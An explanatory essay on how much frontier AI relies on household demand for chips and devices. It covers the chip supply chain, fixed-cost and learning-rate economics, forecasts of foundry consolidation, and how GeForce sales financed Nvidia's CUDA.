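# How much frontier AI depends on consumer demand for chips and devices

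## Chips, their buyers and what it means to depend on them

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time and the work of building them. Developers train and run these models on chips in data centres. For decades the chip industry relied heavily on households buying computers, games machines and phones, but a few companies building AI data centres now place some of its largest orders. Does frontier AI still need household buyers, and what would happen to it if households cut their spending for several years? The answer depends on who pays for which part of a chip, and on what "need" means.

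### Why computing matters

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers to improve the model's outputs, and every adjustment takes computation. A developer with more computing power can train a larger model, feed it more data or give it more practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. For more than a decade, models trained with more computing power have generally been more capable. Models also need computing power after training, and one that works through a problem at length before answering uses far more than one that replies at once. According to Nvidia's *Annual Review* (2026), running models has overtaken training as the dominant workload, though Nvidia sells chips for both and has an incentive to emphasize the growth.

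More computing explains only part of AI's progress, because the companies that bought the most chips also hired many of the best researchers, who found better methods. Getting the same AI capability from less computing is called algorithmic progress, and its contribution is hard to separate from that of the chips. Developers' budgets do indicate how much they value computing. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports that chips and computing time account for 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists.

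Those budgets buy much more computing than they used to. Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2016, the P100, cost $5,700. The H100 of 2022 cost $34,000, but Epoch AI calculates that its price-performance, the amount of computation per dollar, was seventeen times the P100's. Since an H100 also cost about six times as much, it did roughly a hundred times the work of a P100.

### One accelerator, from design to use

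Nvidia's B300 is a GPU (graphics processing unit), a type of chip that engineers first built to draw game images and that does many calculations in parallel. It is also an AI accelerator, a broader term for data-centre chips built or adapted to train and run AI models. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are accelerators too, though neither descends from a graphics chip.

Nvidia designs the B300 and writes the software that runs on it, but leaves the manufacturing to others. About 31,000 of its 42,000 employees work in research and development. Nvidia pays TSMC of Taiwan to manufacture its design. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others, and a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers is called a fab. Each generation of chip manufacturing technology is called a node and has a name such as 3-nanometre. The newest nodes are known as the leading edge. The B300 belongs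 to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which uses TSMC's 4N and 4NP processes, according to Epoch AI. The newer Rubin generation moves to a 3-nanometre process. TSMC makes the part that does the calculating roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships.

TSMC in turn pays the makers of its tools, including ASML of the Netherlands, the only company that builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. It also has to spend money on new production long before earning any from it. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said it takes five to seven years to develop a new node, build the capacity and reach volume production. Capital spending, which goes into long-lived assets such as fabs, was $15.7 billion in that quarter, against revenue of $40.2 billion.

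A chip's processor needs memory beside it to work. Phones and personal computers use DRAM, the standard working memory. Accelerators use HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, which stacks layers of DRAM so that data reaches the processor much faster. A B300 carries 288 gigabytes of it. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all HBM, and Nvidia buys from all three. TSMC joins the memory and the processor in a single package. By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), so more of the component spending went to the memory makers than to the foundry.

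These suppliers receive less than half of what customers pay for a B300. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026, so it spent about 25 cents of each dollar of revenue on the cost of what it sold. But it makes commitments to suppliers far ahead of sales. Its supply commitments had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion by November, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

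Server builders can be Nvidia's suppliers or its customers. Nvidia pays contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet to assemble, test and package its products. But server manufacturers also buy from Nvidia, build complete systems and sell them on. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, attributes 21%, 17% and 16% of revenue to three unnamed direct customers. Direct customers may not be the ones who use the chips, so sales figures by country alone don't show who is ultimately paying. In *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts, Nvidia estimates that 76% of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from customers with headquarters in Taiwan was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

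The end customer is often a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. It pays for the servers, the building and the electricity. It uses some of the computing for its own products, and most hyperscalers rent out much of the rest to customers that include AI developers such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing under its contracts. The same three companies resell its models.

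Anthropic gets its money from customers and investors. Customers brought in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNBC figures quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). Investors have put in $141 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Some investors in AI developers are also their suppliers. Nvidia put $18.6 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds in the quarter to April 2026, and acknowledged that some of the recipients are AI developers who may buy its chips or use them through a cloud company. Some of the money therefore returns to the suppliers that invested it, so revenue at one step of the supply chain is weaker evidence of demand from outside the chain than it looks.

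Real chains are often shorter than this one. Google designs its own accelerators, runs them in its own data centres and trains its own models on them, although it too relies on TSMC and the memory makers. Nearly all frontier models developed outside China depend on TSMC and the same three memory companies, and these companies also supply the makers of phones and computers.

### Direct and indirect consumer demand

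Consumer demand in this context is household spending that ends up paying for chips, and it gets there in two ways.

Direct demand is spending on devices. When someone buys a phone, its maker uses part of the price to pay TSMC for the processor and a memory company for the DRAM. Those chips will not train a frontier model, but the payments help cover the cost of fabs, machines and engineering knowledge that can also be used to make accelerators.

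Indirect demand is household spending on other goods and services that ends up funding computing through advertising, retail or subscriptions. Suppose a shoe company pays Meta to advertise on Facebook, and someone who sees the advertisement buys the shoes. Part of the price covers the advertisement, and Meta can spend part of that income on a data centre full of accelerators. The buyer has helped to pay for AI hardware without buying any electronics. The hardware may also bring in more advertising. On its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia credited AI recommendation systems at Meta with getting people to spend more time on apps such as Facebook and Threads. A household's chatbot subscription is also indirect demand, with fewer steps between the payment and the hardware.

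This definition needs a limit, because a business purchase can usually be traced back to a household eventually. A bank that pays for AI coding tools has depositors, and a steel company's products end up in somebody's car. A useful place to stop is at the seller that takes money from households, or from advertisers trying to reach them, and spends it on computing or passes it to a company that does. The bank's software budget falls outside that limit and counts as business demand. It could still shrink in a recession, but for the bank's own reasons and perhaps at a different time.

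### Three meanings of "depends"

The question of whether frontier AI depends on consumers can be understood in three ways. It can mean asking whether the technology would exist if households had never bought games, computers and phones. It can also mean asking who is paying for the chips and the fabs now, or what AI developers would lose if consumers stopped buying. People who argue about the subject often have different questions in mind, and evidence that settles one may do little to answer the others.

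Frontier AI may owe much to gamers' past demand for GPUs, but gaming now supplies only a small share of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia writes in its Form 10-Q that demand for 3D graphics and the scale of the gaming market allowed it to turn its GPU designs into platforms for science and AI. The claim is plausible, but a company's account of itself is not proof, and another buyer might have paid for a similar chip later. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that data centres supplied about 93% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026. The remaining $8.2 billion includes gaming cards.

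If gamers stopped buying tomorrow, Nvidia would lose some of that $8.2 billion in quarterly sales. Its operating income in the same quarter was $77.5 billion, so it could replace the lost sales from profit and still pay for all its research. Gaming chips may have been essential to the origin of AI hardware, but they could now disappear without much harm to the budget for the next accelerator.

That answer holds only if households give up gaming cards but keep spending on everything else. If they cut back on everything, advertisers sell less and spend less on ads, which leaves hyperscalers with less income to buy accelerators. The resulting loss could be large even though consumers directly account for only a small share of Nvidia's sales.

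The length of the slump also matters, because losing consumer demand could help AI developers at first and hurt them later. Phones, personal computers and networking equipment compete with AI for leading-edge wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the four main US designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025. A business professor writes in Stuff, a South African technology magazine, that AI data centres are also drawing scarce memory capacity away from consumer devices. If phone sales collapsed for a year, AI companies might find wafers and memory easier to get. If sales stayed down for ten years, TSMC and the memory makers would have to plan each new generation of factories without one large group of customers.

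### What a long contraction might bring

A long contraction here means that household spending and business investment fall and stay low for several years. Most discussion of how this would affect frontier AI focuses on two outcomes.

One possibility is a stall, in which hyperscalers cancel orders, investors stop covering the gap between developers' income and their computing bills, and chipmakers postpone new fabs. The computing available for frontier AI would then stop growing, or nearly stop, but the chips already in data centres would keep working. In normal times, by Epoch AI's count, a median of 3.9 years passes between the release of a leading AI chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Algorithmic progress could also continue on the old hardware, so capability might slow less than computing does.

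The other is concentration in state and military hands. Governments can still borrow and tax when private buyers can't raise money, and they may regard frontier AI as too important to leave to a weak market. They would then pay for the chips, and could decide who uses them and for what. Governments already buy chips on some scale. Nvidia reports that more than $30 billion of its $216 billion revenue in fiscal 2026 came from "sovereign" AI, meaning sales tied to national AI projects. That figure includes civilian projects, so it doesn't measure military demand.

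Corporate consolidation is a third possibility, and it would not require a government decision. Nvidia warns that companies with less capital may struggle to finance large AI projects. In a contraction, more companies would struggle, and companies with large cash reserves could keep buying chips while their rivals dropped out. An AI developer that could no longer pay for its computing contracts might be acquired by one of the hyperscalers it owed.

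These outcomes can also occur together. Private development might stall while a military programme continued with fewer chips, or a single surviving company might do most of its work for one government.

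## Why large sales volumes pay for advanced chips

The argument that AI needs household buyers starts with the upfront cost of making chips. A manufacturer spends billions of dollars on a new node before it can sell any chips from it, then recovers the money through sales. Selling more chips spreads that cost, so each buyer pays less of it.

### Fixed and variable costs

The average cost of a chip is F/N + v, where N is the number of chips sold. F is the fixed cost of developing the manufacturing process, building the fab and designing the chip. The variable cost, v, covers what each additional chip uses up, such as silicon, chemicals and electricity.

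*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) cites an estimate that Intel sold about 400 million processors a year in the mid-2010s, at a variable cost of about $50 each. The paper assumes that fixed costs were also about $50 per chip, which makes F about $20 billion a year and the average cost about $100. If N then halved to 200 million while F stayed the same, the fixed cost per chip would double to $100 and the average cost would rise to $150. If Intel charged $135 per processor throughout, a yearly profit of $14 billion would become a loss of $3 billion.

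Intel would still have good reason to keep its existing fabs running, because it has already paid for them and each processor brings in $85 more than its variable cost. But it would struggle to pay for the next fab.

When a foundry manufactures a chip, both the designer and the foundry have fixed costs. The designer pays for engineering and for the masks, the stencils used to print a circuit onto silicon. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that these cost about $80 million for a specialised leading-edge chip in 2018, or $30 million on an older node. The foundry pays for the fab, which cost about $7 billion at the time, and spreads that cost over the chips it makes for all its customers, from phone makers to designers of AI accelerators.

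### Learning to make chips that work

Volume also lowers v, because manufacturers learn to make fewer defective chips as they produce more. As much as 90% of output can be defective early in a chip's life, and less than 10% later (Irwin and Klenow, 1994, *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*). Processing a wafer costs about the same whatever the yield (the share of chips that work), so raising the yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of each working chip by almost nine-tenths.

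The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. For years the accepted figure for chips was 28%. Irwin and Klenow traced that figure to a comparison of average prices with total output between 1964 and 1975 that did not control for other factors. Using quarterly data on individual companies' shipments of seven generations of DRAM from 1974 to 1992, they found an average rate of 20%. At that rate, a tenfold increase in cumulative output cuts unit cost by about half.

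Learning makes the effect of a halved market somewhat worse in the Intel example. If sales are half as large from the start of a product's life, the manufacturer is always one doubling of cumulative output behind. Its variable cost per unit is therefore 25% higher, at $62.50 instead of $50, which brings the average cost to $162.50. A slump late in a product's life raises variable cost much less, because one poor year hardly changes cumulative output.

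If experience making one kind of chip carries over to another, phone sales give chipmakers practice as well as money for making later chips. Irwin and Klenow found little carry-over between generations of DRAM, with a marginally significant effect in only two of the seven. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found pervasive carry-over in EPROMs, a type of memory that keeps its contents without power. Both studies cover memory chips from several decades ago.

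Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, provide newer evidence on other kinds of chips. They used 17,089 responses to a quarterly survey in which chip designers reported what they had paid foundries between 2004 and 2019. The learning rate they estimate depends heavily on which experience they count:

| Experience counted | Fall in cost per doubling |
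|---|---|
| A country's own output of the same technology | 4.5% |
| Also its output of other technologies | 12.4% |
| Also other countries' output of the same technology | 22.3% |

The last figure is the least certain. Goldberg and colleagues infer costs from prices, and their data include each foundry's country but not its name. Their evidence for learning across borders is that latecomers such as China enter the market at lower prices than the pioneers did. Early subsidies could also explain the lower prices. The researchers can't rule this out, although they find the same pattern in several other countries.

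The middle figure is more relevant to consumer demand. A "technology" in this study is roughly a node, so the estimate suggests that foundries apply lessons from one node to another. The study assumes, rather than finds, that phone and data-centre chips made on the same node contribute to shared experience, though this is plausible.

Foundries seem to accept lower prices to gain production experience. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that Taiwanese foundries, chiefly TSMC, would have charged about 9% more if they had ignored the effect of current output on future costs. But *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes yield gains to deliberate work by engineers, not to volume alone, and finds that some of the knowledge is lost when a company moves a new process to another plant. A manufacturer that cut its engineering staff in a slump could probably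 fall behind even if its machines kept running.

### The general purpose technology cycle

Chip sales can finance improvements that bring more sales, and this loop can repeat over several generations of chips. It is called the general purpose technology cycle. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg coined the term "general purpose technology" for products with so many uses that better products and bigger markets can drive each other for decades.

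Thompson and Spanuth use computer processors as their main example. The first buyers, many of them military, had a lot of money and problems that were valuable to solve. ENIAC, a 1946 computer, mostly calculated artillery tables. Revenue from these buyers paid for better and cheaper machines, which attracted buyers who could never have justified buying the early ones. Their purchases raised N, so manufacturers could afford a larger F for the next generation.

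In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for calculator chips. Intel built a processor that software could adapt to other jobs, which helped widen the market because Intel could sell the same design to other customers. Sales of personal computers grew by an average of 9% a year between 2000 and 2010. Intel spent $183 billion on research and new fabs in the decade to 2017.

Profits from past sales can pay directly for investment in advanced chips. Expected sales also matter because investors lend against them, so the cycle of sales and investment can weaken before sales fall if investors stop expecting those future sales.

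Having many uses does not guarantee that a product's sales will pay for continued improvement. Around 1917 the Hamilton-Beach Company sold a household motor for $11.50 that could drive a sewing machine and other appliances. Its sales could in principle have paid for ever better universal motors, but powerful motors stayed expensive, and manufacturers ended up building a different motor for each appliance. Thompson and Spanuth argue that processors stayed general-purpose for so long because their performance per dollar improved much faster than that of motors.

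The cycle also runs in reverse. When chips improve slowly, people keep their old computers longer. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that customers had gone from replacing PCs every four years to every five or six. If the number of PCs in use stays the same, moving from four years to six cuts annual sales by a third. Manufacturers then have less money for the next generation of chips, so it arrives later or improves less, and customers have even less reason to upgrade.

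Thompson and Spanuth describe a reverse cycle that starts with a technical slowdown. A long economic contraction would also start one, because households with less money would put off buying devices. That would leave too little money for new chips, even if engineers still knew how to make them.

### When a specialised chip beats a universal one

Buyers can also switch to another kind of chip. A universal processor, such as the CPU of a personal computer, can run almost any program, while a specialised one handles fewer tasks but faster. GPUs fall in between because they suit any task that splits into many similar calculations.

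Thompson and Spanuth compare two ways to spend the same sum. One is to buy a single specialised chip and use it for T years. The other is to buy a series of universal chips over those years, each better than the last. The specialised chip is worth buying if it does more work in total. The two options tie when:

P_s/P_u = (e^(rT) − 1)/(rT)

P_s is the constant speed of the specialised chip and P_u is the universal chip's starting speed, so the left-hand side is the speed-up from specialising. The growth rate r is the natural logarithm of one plus the yearly improvement in universal chips, which gives 0.39 for an improvement of 48% and 0.077 for 8%. The right-hand side is the average speed of universal chips over the T years, as a multiple of their starting speed. A specialised chip is therefore the better choice if it is faster than universal chips are on average while it is in use.

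Sales volume affects T, the number of years over which the two chips are compared. When a specialised chip sells in small numbers, each one carries a large share of the fixed cost, so its price would buy many universal chips and T is long. Thompson and Spanuth assume a variable cost of $50 for either chip, another $50 of fixed cost for each universal chip, and four years of use before a universal chip is replaced. They assume a total fixed cost of $30 million for the specialised chip. These assumptions give T = (m/2)(1 + F/(vN)), where m is the four years of use, and F, v and N are the specialised chip's total fixed cost, variable cost per chip and number sold.

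If a company makes 83,000 specialised chips, each costs $411, including about $361 of fixed costs. The same money buys just over four universal chips, which would last about 16 years if used one after another. If universal chips get 48% faster each year, their speed over those 16 years would average nearly 100 times what it was at the start, so a specialised chip that starts out 100 times faster only just breaks even.

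Universal chips did improve that fast in 2000–2004, measured as performance per dollar. By 2008–2013 the rate had dropped to 8%. The number of chips needed to justify specialising fell with it:

| Speed-up from specialising | Break-even volume at 48% a year | Break-even volume at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

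The direction of this result is more trustworthy than the numbers. With only 15,000 specialised chips made, each costs $2,050, as much as 20 universal chips, and the comparison runs for 82 years, far longer than anyone uses a processor. The direction doesn't depend on such a long period, because a one-off gain from specialising takes longer to wear away when universal chips improve more slowly.

The table also leaves out the cost of rewriting software, which Thompson and Spanuth estimate at $11 per line of code. That adds about $1 million for a program of 100,000 lines, but around $500 million for one the size of Microsoft Office. Such costs keep many users on universal chips. They also keep users who have already switched from going back, since that would mean rewriting the software again.

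Google's internal demand alone was large enough to justify designing a specialised chip. In 2013 it calculated that its data-centre capacity would have to double if people used voice search for three minutes a day. It designed the first TPU in 15 months, which outside experts estimate cost tens of millions of dollars.

### One manufacturer by 2032?

Each buyer who leaves makes it harder for chipmakers to cover the fixed costs of universal chips, which were already rising quickly. According to Thompson and Spanuth, the cost of a leading-edge fab rose by 11% a year over about 25 years, or 13% including process development. At 11%, the cost doubles every six to seven years, more slowly than the four years chipmakers joke about. The 2021 version of *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* mentions TSMC's plan for a 3-nanometre plant costing $19.5 billion, nearly three times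 the 2017 estimate of $7 billion, though the two plants may differ in size.

Chip sales grew by only 5% a year between 1996 and 2016, more slowly than manufacturers' costs. For a while, the surviving companies made up the difference by taking over the customers of those that dropped out. The number of manufacturers with a leading-edge fab fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four by 2014–2016: Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries. If they had all been the same size, the average market share would have grown by 14% a year, enough to cover the rising costs. GlobalFoundries then dropped out in 2018. With so few companies left, there isn't much more market share to gain this way.

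Thompson and Spanuth projected these trends forward and concluded that the leading edge would be able to support only one manufacturer by sometime between 2026 and 2032. At that point, the yearly cost of keeping a single facility up to date would equal the industry's yearly revenue. The earlier date assumes that the market doesn't grow, and the later one that it grows by 5% a year. Both assume that leading-edge chips bring in 30% of industry revenue and that a new facility is needed every two years.

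These dates are less precise than they look. They depend heavily on the starting cost, but the note that explains the calculation gives growth rates without spelling out that cost. If a new node starts at $14 billion, split evenly between the fab and development and spread over two years, its cost would overtake leading-edge revenue in about 2039 in a market that never grows. If the starting cost is instead the $25 billion that Intel spent on research and facilities in 2017, this would happen in about 2029.

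In late 2026, three companies still manufacture leading-edge chips. Samsung began production on a 2-nanometre-class node around the middle of 2025, Intel followed in November and TSMC in December, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*. Intel started on development lines, while TSMC started at two high-volume fabs.

Intel, Samsung and TSMC are in very different financial shape. Intel's foundry business lost about $2.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of $5.8 billion, most of which came from other parts of Intel, according to 권 (2026) in *삼성전자, 美 테일러로 파운드리 승부수…인텔과 맞불*. Intel has since sold $20 billion of new shares, and the US government already owned 9.9% of the company. Samsung's foundry aims for a turnaround in 2028, according to Tsai (2026) in *TSMC 3nm lead times surpass one year as Samsung faces Intel*. TSMC leads Samsung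 by 66.6 percentage points, according to Design & Reuse's *TSMC to Double 2nm Production Capacity by 2027*.

The forecast was wrong about the number of manufacturers, at least for the earliest dates in its range, but closer on the economics. TSMC earns enough from its foundry customers to pay comfortably for leading-edge manufacturing. Samsung and Intel remain at the leading edge partly because shareholders, sister businesses and governments have been willing to wait for returns. SemiAnalysis' *Clash of the Foundries* says rising costs could push Samsung or Intel out, but also describes a possible newcomer, Rapidus, backed by the Japanese government.

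TSMC's success may also give Samsung and Intel a chance to win customers. TSMC can't make enough 2-nanometre chips, and Amazon and Google are reportedly considering Samsung instead (Lee, 2026, *TSMC's 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*). *Intel 18A vs Samsung SF2 vs TSMC N2* (TechInsights, 2026) estimates Samsung's 2-nanometre yields at only 50% to 60%. More orders would give Samsung the practice to improve them, but customers want better yields before they order. Intel plans to mass-produce its next node, 14A, in 2028, but an analyst cited in *TSMC's 2nm lead widens, Intel 14A slips beyond 2030* (Chang, 2026) expects it to take at least two years longer.

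Thompson and Spanuth projected a monopoly to argue that the trends couldn't continue, not because they expected one. They argued that manufacturers would have to slow the release of new nodes dramatically. Many of the people they interviewed in 2018 doubted that going beyond 7 nanometres would be worth it, but the industry has since gone well past that. TSMC planned its 3-nanometre plant for 2022 and reached volume production at 2 nanometres at the end of 2025, a gap of about three years. That is slower than the two-year cycle Intel kept until 2016, but not dramatically so.

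The market has grown faster than Thompson and Spanuth assumed. Their figures imply that leading-edge chips brought in about $100 billion worldwide in 2016. At its second-quarter 2026 rate, TSMC alone takes in about $160 billion a year, although part of that comes from older nodes. Customers are also paying more for the same product. 권 reports that leading-edge wafer prices have risen by about 30% in two years, and Tsai reports that customers wait more than a year for 3-nanometre orders. Thompson and Spanuth allowed for prices rising in response to costs, but not for a group of buyers willing to both pay those prices and wait.

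### What a rich market can pay for

Thompson and Spanuth predicted that computing would split into a "fast lane" of applications with their own well-funded chips and a "slow lane" of everything else. An application gets into the fast lane if specialised hardware speeds it up a lot and enough buyers want that hardware. AI meets both conditions, and Thompson and Spanuth expected AI developers to be among the users who would do well.

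AI also meets the second condition, but by having rich buyers rather than many. A manufacturer covers its fixed cost when N × (p − v) reaches F, where p is the price of a chip. If each chip earns $50 above its variable cost, covering a fixed cost of $20 billion takes 400 million sales. If each earns $20,000, it takes one million. Nvidia's margins on chips that sell for tens of thousands of dollars put AI much nearer the $20,000 case. A specialised market that is large and rich enough can therefore pay for its own progress, even if ordinary computers hardly improve.

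High prices can't fully replace volume, though. A fab gets much less practice from making a million accelerators than from making hundreds of millions of phone chips, and because accelerators are so large, a single defect can waste far more silicon. TechInsights notes that the first 2-nanometre products, which include Samsung's Exynos 2600 phone processor and Intel's Panther Lake PC processor, are not AI data-centre chips. Nvidia's Rubin accelerators are one node behind, so some of a new node's early, low-yield production still goes to consumer devices.

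The model also leaves out the largest expense, the fab. Thompson and Spanuth assume that universal and specialised chips can both use the best manufacturing process available at the time. Google could use their equation to decide whether to design its own chip, but only by assuming that someone has paid for the fab. For the fast lane to be self-sufficient, AI buyers would have to cover the foundry's fixed costs as well as the designer's. Whether they could depends on how much of the foundries' revenue they already provide.

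## How video gamers paid for the GPU and its software

Nvidia's AI accelerators descend from graphics cards that people bought to play games. CUDA, the software platform that lets programmers run general calculations on Nvidia's GPUs, spread on the same cards. Gamers' purchases financed improvements that attracted scientists and later AI developers, an example of the general purpose technology cycle.

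### From drawing pixels to general calculation

A 3D game represents its world as many small triangles. To draw one frame, the computer works out where the corners of each triangle fall on the screen, then calculates a colour for every pixel. It repeats the same few calculations for hundreds of thousands of pixels, dozens of times a second, and almost no pixel's result depends on another's. A chip with many simple arithmetic units can therefore process many pixels at once.

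In 1997 Nvidia had about six months of cash left, enough for one attempt at a new chip. Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive, told the podcast Acquired that the company made the RIVA 128 as large and fast as it could, at a higher cost than he thought any competitor would accept. He was counting on enthusiasts to pay for the fastest card because 3D graphics were never good enough. The bet worked, but the RIVA 128 could only draw graphics. Nvidia had built the sequence of calculations into the circuits, so programmers could adjust only the settings.

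In a March 2026 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Jensen Huang*), Huang describes how Nvidia loosened that restriction. The first step was the programmable pixel shader, a short program that the chip runs for each pixel. It let games studios write their own lighting effects and let anyone else choose which calculations the chip did. But early shaders used low-precision numbers, which were precise enough for colours but not for most science.

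Nvidia then gave its shaders 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, or FP32. A screen colour needs only 256 levels each of red, green and blue. If a program stores values between 0 and 1 in 256 steps, neighbouring values are about 0.004 apart, so rounding erases a change from 0.5 to 0.5001. Training a neural network consists largely of such small changes, and FP32 keeps about seven significant digits, enough to record them. Nvidia's version was also compatible with the standard that ordinary processors follow, so scientists could move their programs to a GPU and expect much the same answers. Huang says this was when researchers working on stream processors, chips that pass long streams of data through the same operations, discovered Nvidia.

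The next addition was Cg, a shader language similar to C, which many scientists already used. Cg made GPU programs easier to write, but scientists still had to set up their calculations as drawing tasks, storing the data as images and reading the answers from pixels.

With CUDA, programmers no longer had to disguise their calculations as graphics. A programmer writes a function in C and tells the GPU to run thousands of copies, or threads, each on a different piece of the data. Threads can read and write the card's memory directly, and those in the same group can exchange results through a small, fast memory on the chip. This design suits neural networks. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs takes about 16.8 million multiplications, but each output is a separate sum, so different threads can work on different outputs at the same time.

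### The decision to put CUDA on every card

Huang chose to put CUDA on GeForce, Nvidia's line for consumer PCs, instead of keeping it for expensive professional products. GeForce buyers got it whether or not they had any use for it. He reasoned that programmers choose a platform mainly for its installed base, the number of machines already able to run their software. His example is x86, the design behind most PC processors, which outlasted many rivals that engineers considered more elegant. Nvidia was already selling millions of GeForce chips a year. Competing platforms such as OpenCL appeared, but a student with a gaming PC would already own the hardware for CUDA.

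Huang says CUDA raised the cost of a GeForce chip by 50% at a time when Nvidia's gross margin was 35%. On those figures, a chip that sold for $100 would have cost $65 to supply before CUDA and $97.50 afterwards, leaving $2.50 to pay for research, salaries and everything else. Nvidia couldn't pass the increase on, because gamers would pay only a certain price, whatever the chip cost to make. Huang warned the board that margins would suffer. He hoped to earn the money back by selling CUDA chips for workstations and supercomputers, where customers might pay more, but he says this took a decade. In his account, Nvidia's market value fell from about $6 billion to $8 billion to about $1.5 billion.

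### What Nvidia reported at the time

Nvidia's annual reports support parts of this story, but not the size or timing of the damage. These figures come from Nvidia's *FY2008 Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2008) and Nvidia's *Fiscal Year 2010 Form 10-K* (2010):

| Fiscal year ending in January | Revenue | Gross margin | Research and development | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $2.38 billion | 38.3% | $357 million | $337 million |
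| 2007 | $3.07 billion | 42.4% | $554 million | $453 million |
| 2008 | $4.10 billion | 45.6% | $692 million | $836 million |
| 2009 | $3.42 billion | 34.3% | $856 million | −$71 million |
| 2010 | $3.33 billion | 35.4% | $909 million | −$99 million |

The first cards able to run CUDA, the GeForce 8 series, went on sale in late 2006. Nvidia's gross margin rose that year and again the next, when it reached a company record. Nvidia attributed the increase partly to the GeForce 8 series, which generally earned higher margins than earlier generations. The margin could not have risen if costs had increased by half while prices and everything else stayed the same.

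Huang may mean that a GeForce chip cost 50% more than the same chip would have cost without CUDA. The GeForce 8 cards were also much better at games, so Nvidia could charge more for them, and its margins might have been even higher without CUDA. The accounts don't list CUDA as a separate cost, so we can't confirm this from them.

Margins fell by 11.3 percentage points two years after the launch, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2009. Nvidia attributed about six of those points to faulty chips. Some notebook graphics chips were failing at high rates because of a weak combination of chip and packaging materials, and Nvidia set aside $196 million for repairs and replacements. Extra write-downs of unsold stock came to about $50 million, or another 1.5 points. Nvidia attributed much of the rest to price cuts forced by competitors and a shift towards cheaper products. CUDA could have worsened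 the effect of the price cuts by making the chips more expensive to produce, but Nvidia did not mention it as a cause.

The financial crisis reduced sales as well. Nvidia reported revenue of $481 million for the quarter to January 2009, 60% less than a year earlier. Its operating result for the full year was $907 million worse than the year before. The faulty chips accounted for $189 million of that after insurance, and other losses of gross profit for about $506 million. Spending on research and development rose by $164 million. Some of that increase must have gone to CUDA, though Nvidia was also developing phone processors and chipsets. Nvidia made a loss the following year, but it would have made a profit without a one-off charge of $140 million for buying back employees' stock options.

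Nvidia's shares reached a low of $5.75 in the quarter to January 2009. With about 548 million shares outstanding, the company was worth roughly $3.2 billion, twice the figure Huang remembers. He may be thinking of an earlier slump, because in January 2003, well before CUDA, the shares stood at less than half their January 2009 price. Over the year to January 2009, Nvidia's shares lost 69% of their value, while an index of semiconductor companies lost 40%. The financial crisis explains a large part of Nvidia's fall but not all of it, because the shares had already dropped from $25.35 to $10.70 in the quarter to July 2008, when Nvidia announced the chip fault and before the worst of the crisis.

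Margins recovered faster than Huang's "decade" suggests. Nvidia's *2011 Annual Review* (2011) reports a record 48.1% in the last quarter of fiscal 2011, and Nvidia reported 51.4% for the whole of fiscal 2012. Data centres did take about a decade to become a large source of revenue. CUDA was expensive and brought little immediate return, but Nvidia kept funding it through two years of losses. The evidence doesn't support blaming CUDA for most of those losses.

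### Profit for research, and hardware on the desk

Consumer sales gave GPU computing two advantages, and the first was money. In fiscal 2008 the division that sold GeForce chips brought in $2.52 billion. Nvidia's professional division, which sold workstation graphics and the new Tesla line for scientific computing, brought in $588 million. That would not have covered the company's research and development even if the professional chips had cost nothing to make. The shortfall grew during the recession. By fiscal 2010 professional sales were down to $510 million, against a research budget of $909 million.

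Gamers weren't the only ones who paid. People also bought PCs with GeForce chips for photo editing or office work, and Nvidia's shareholders bore part of the cost of CUDA by forgoing possible profits. But only a product that sold in the millions could fund years of work for a small scientific market. The hosts of Acquired estimate that Nvidia has put roughly 10,000 person-years into CUDA.

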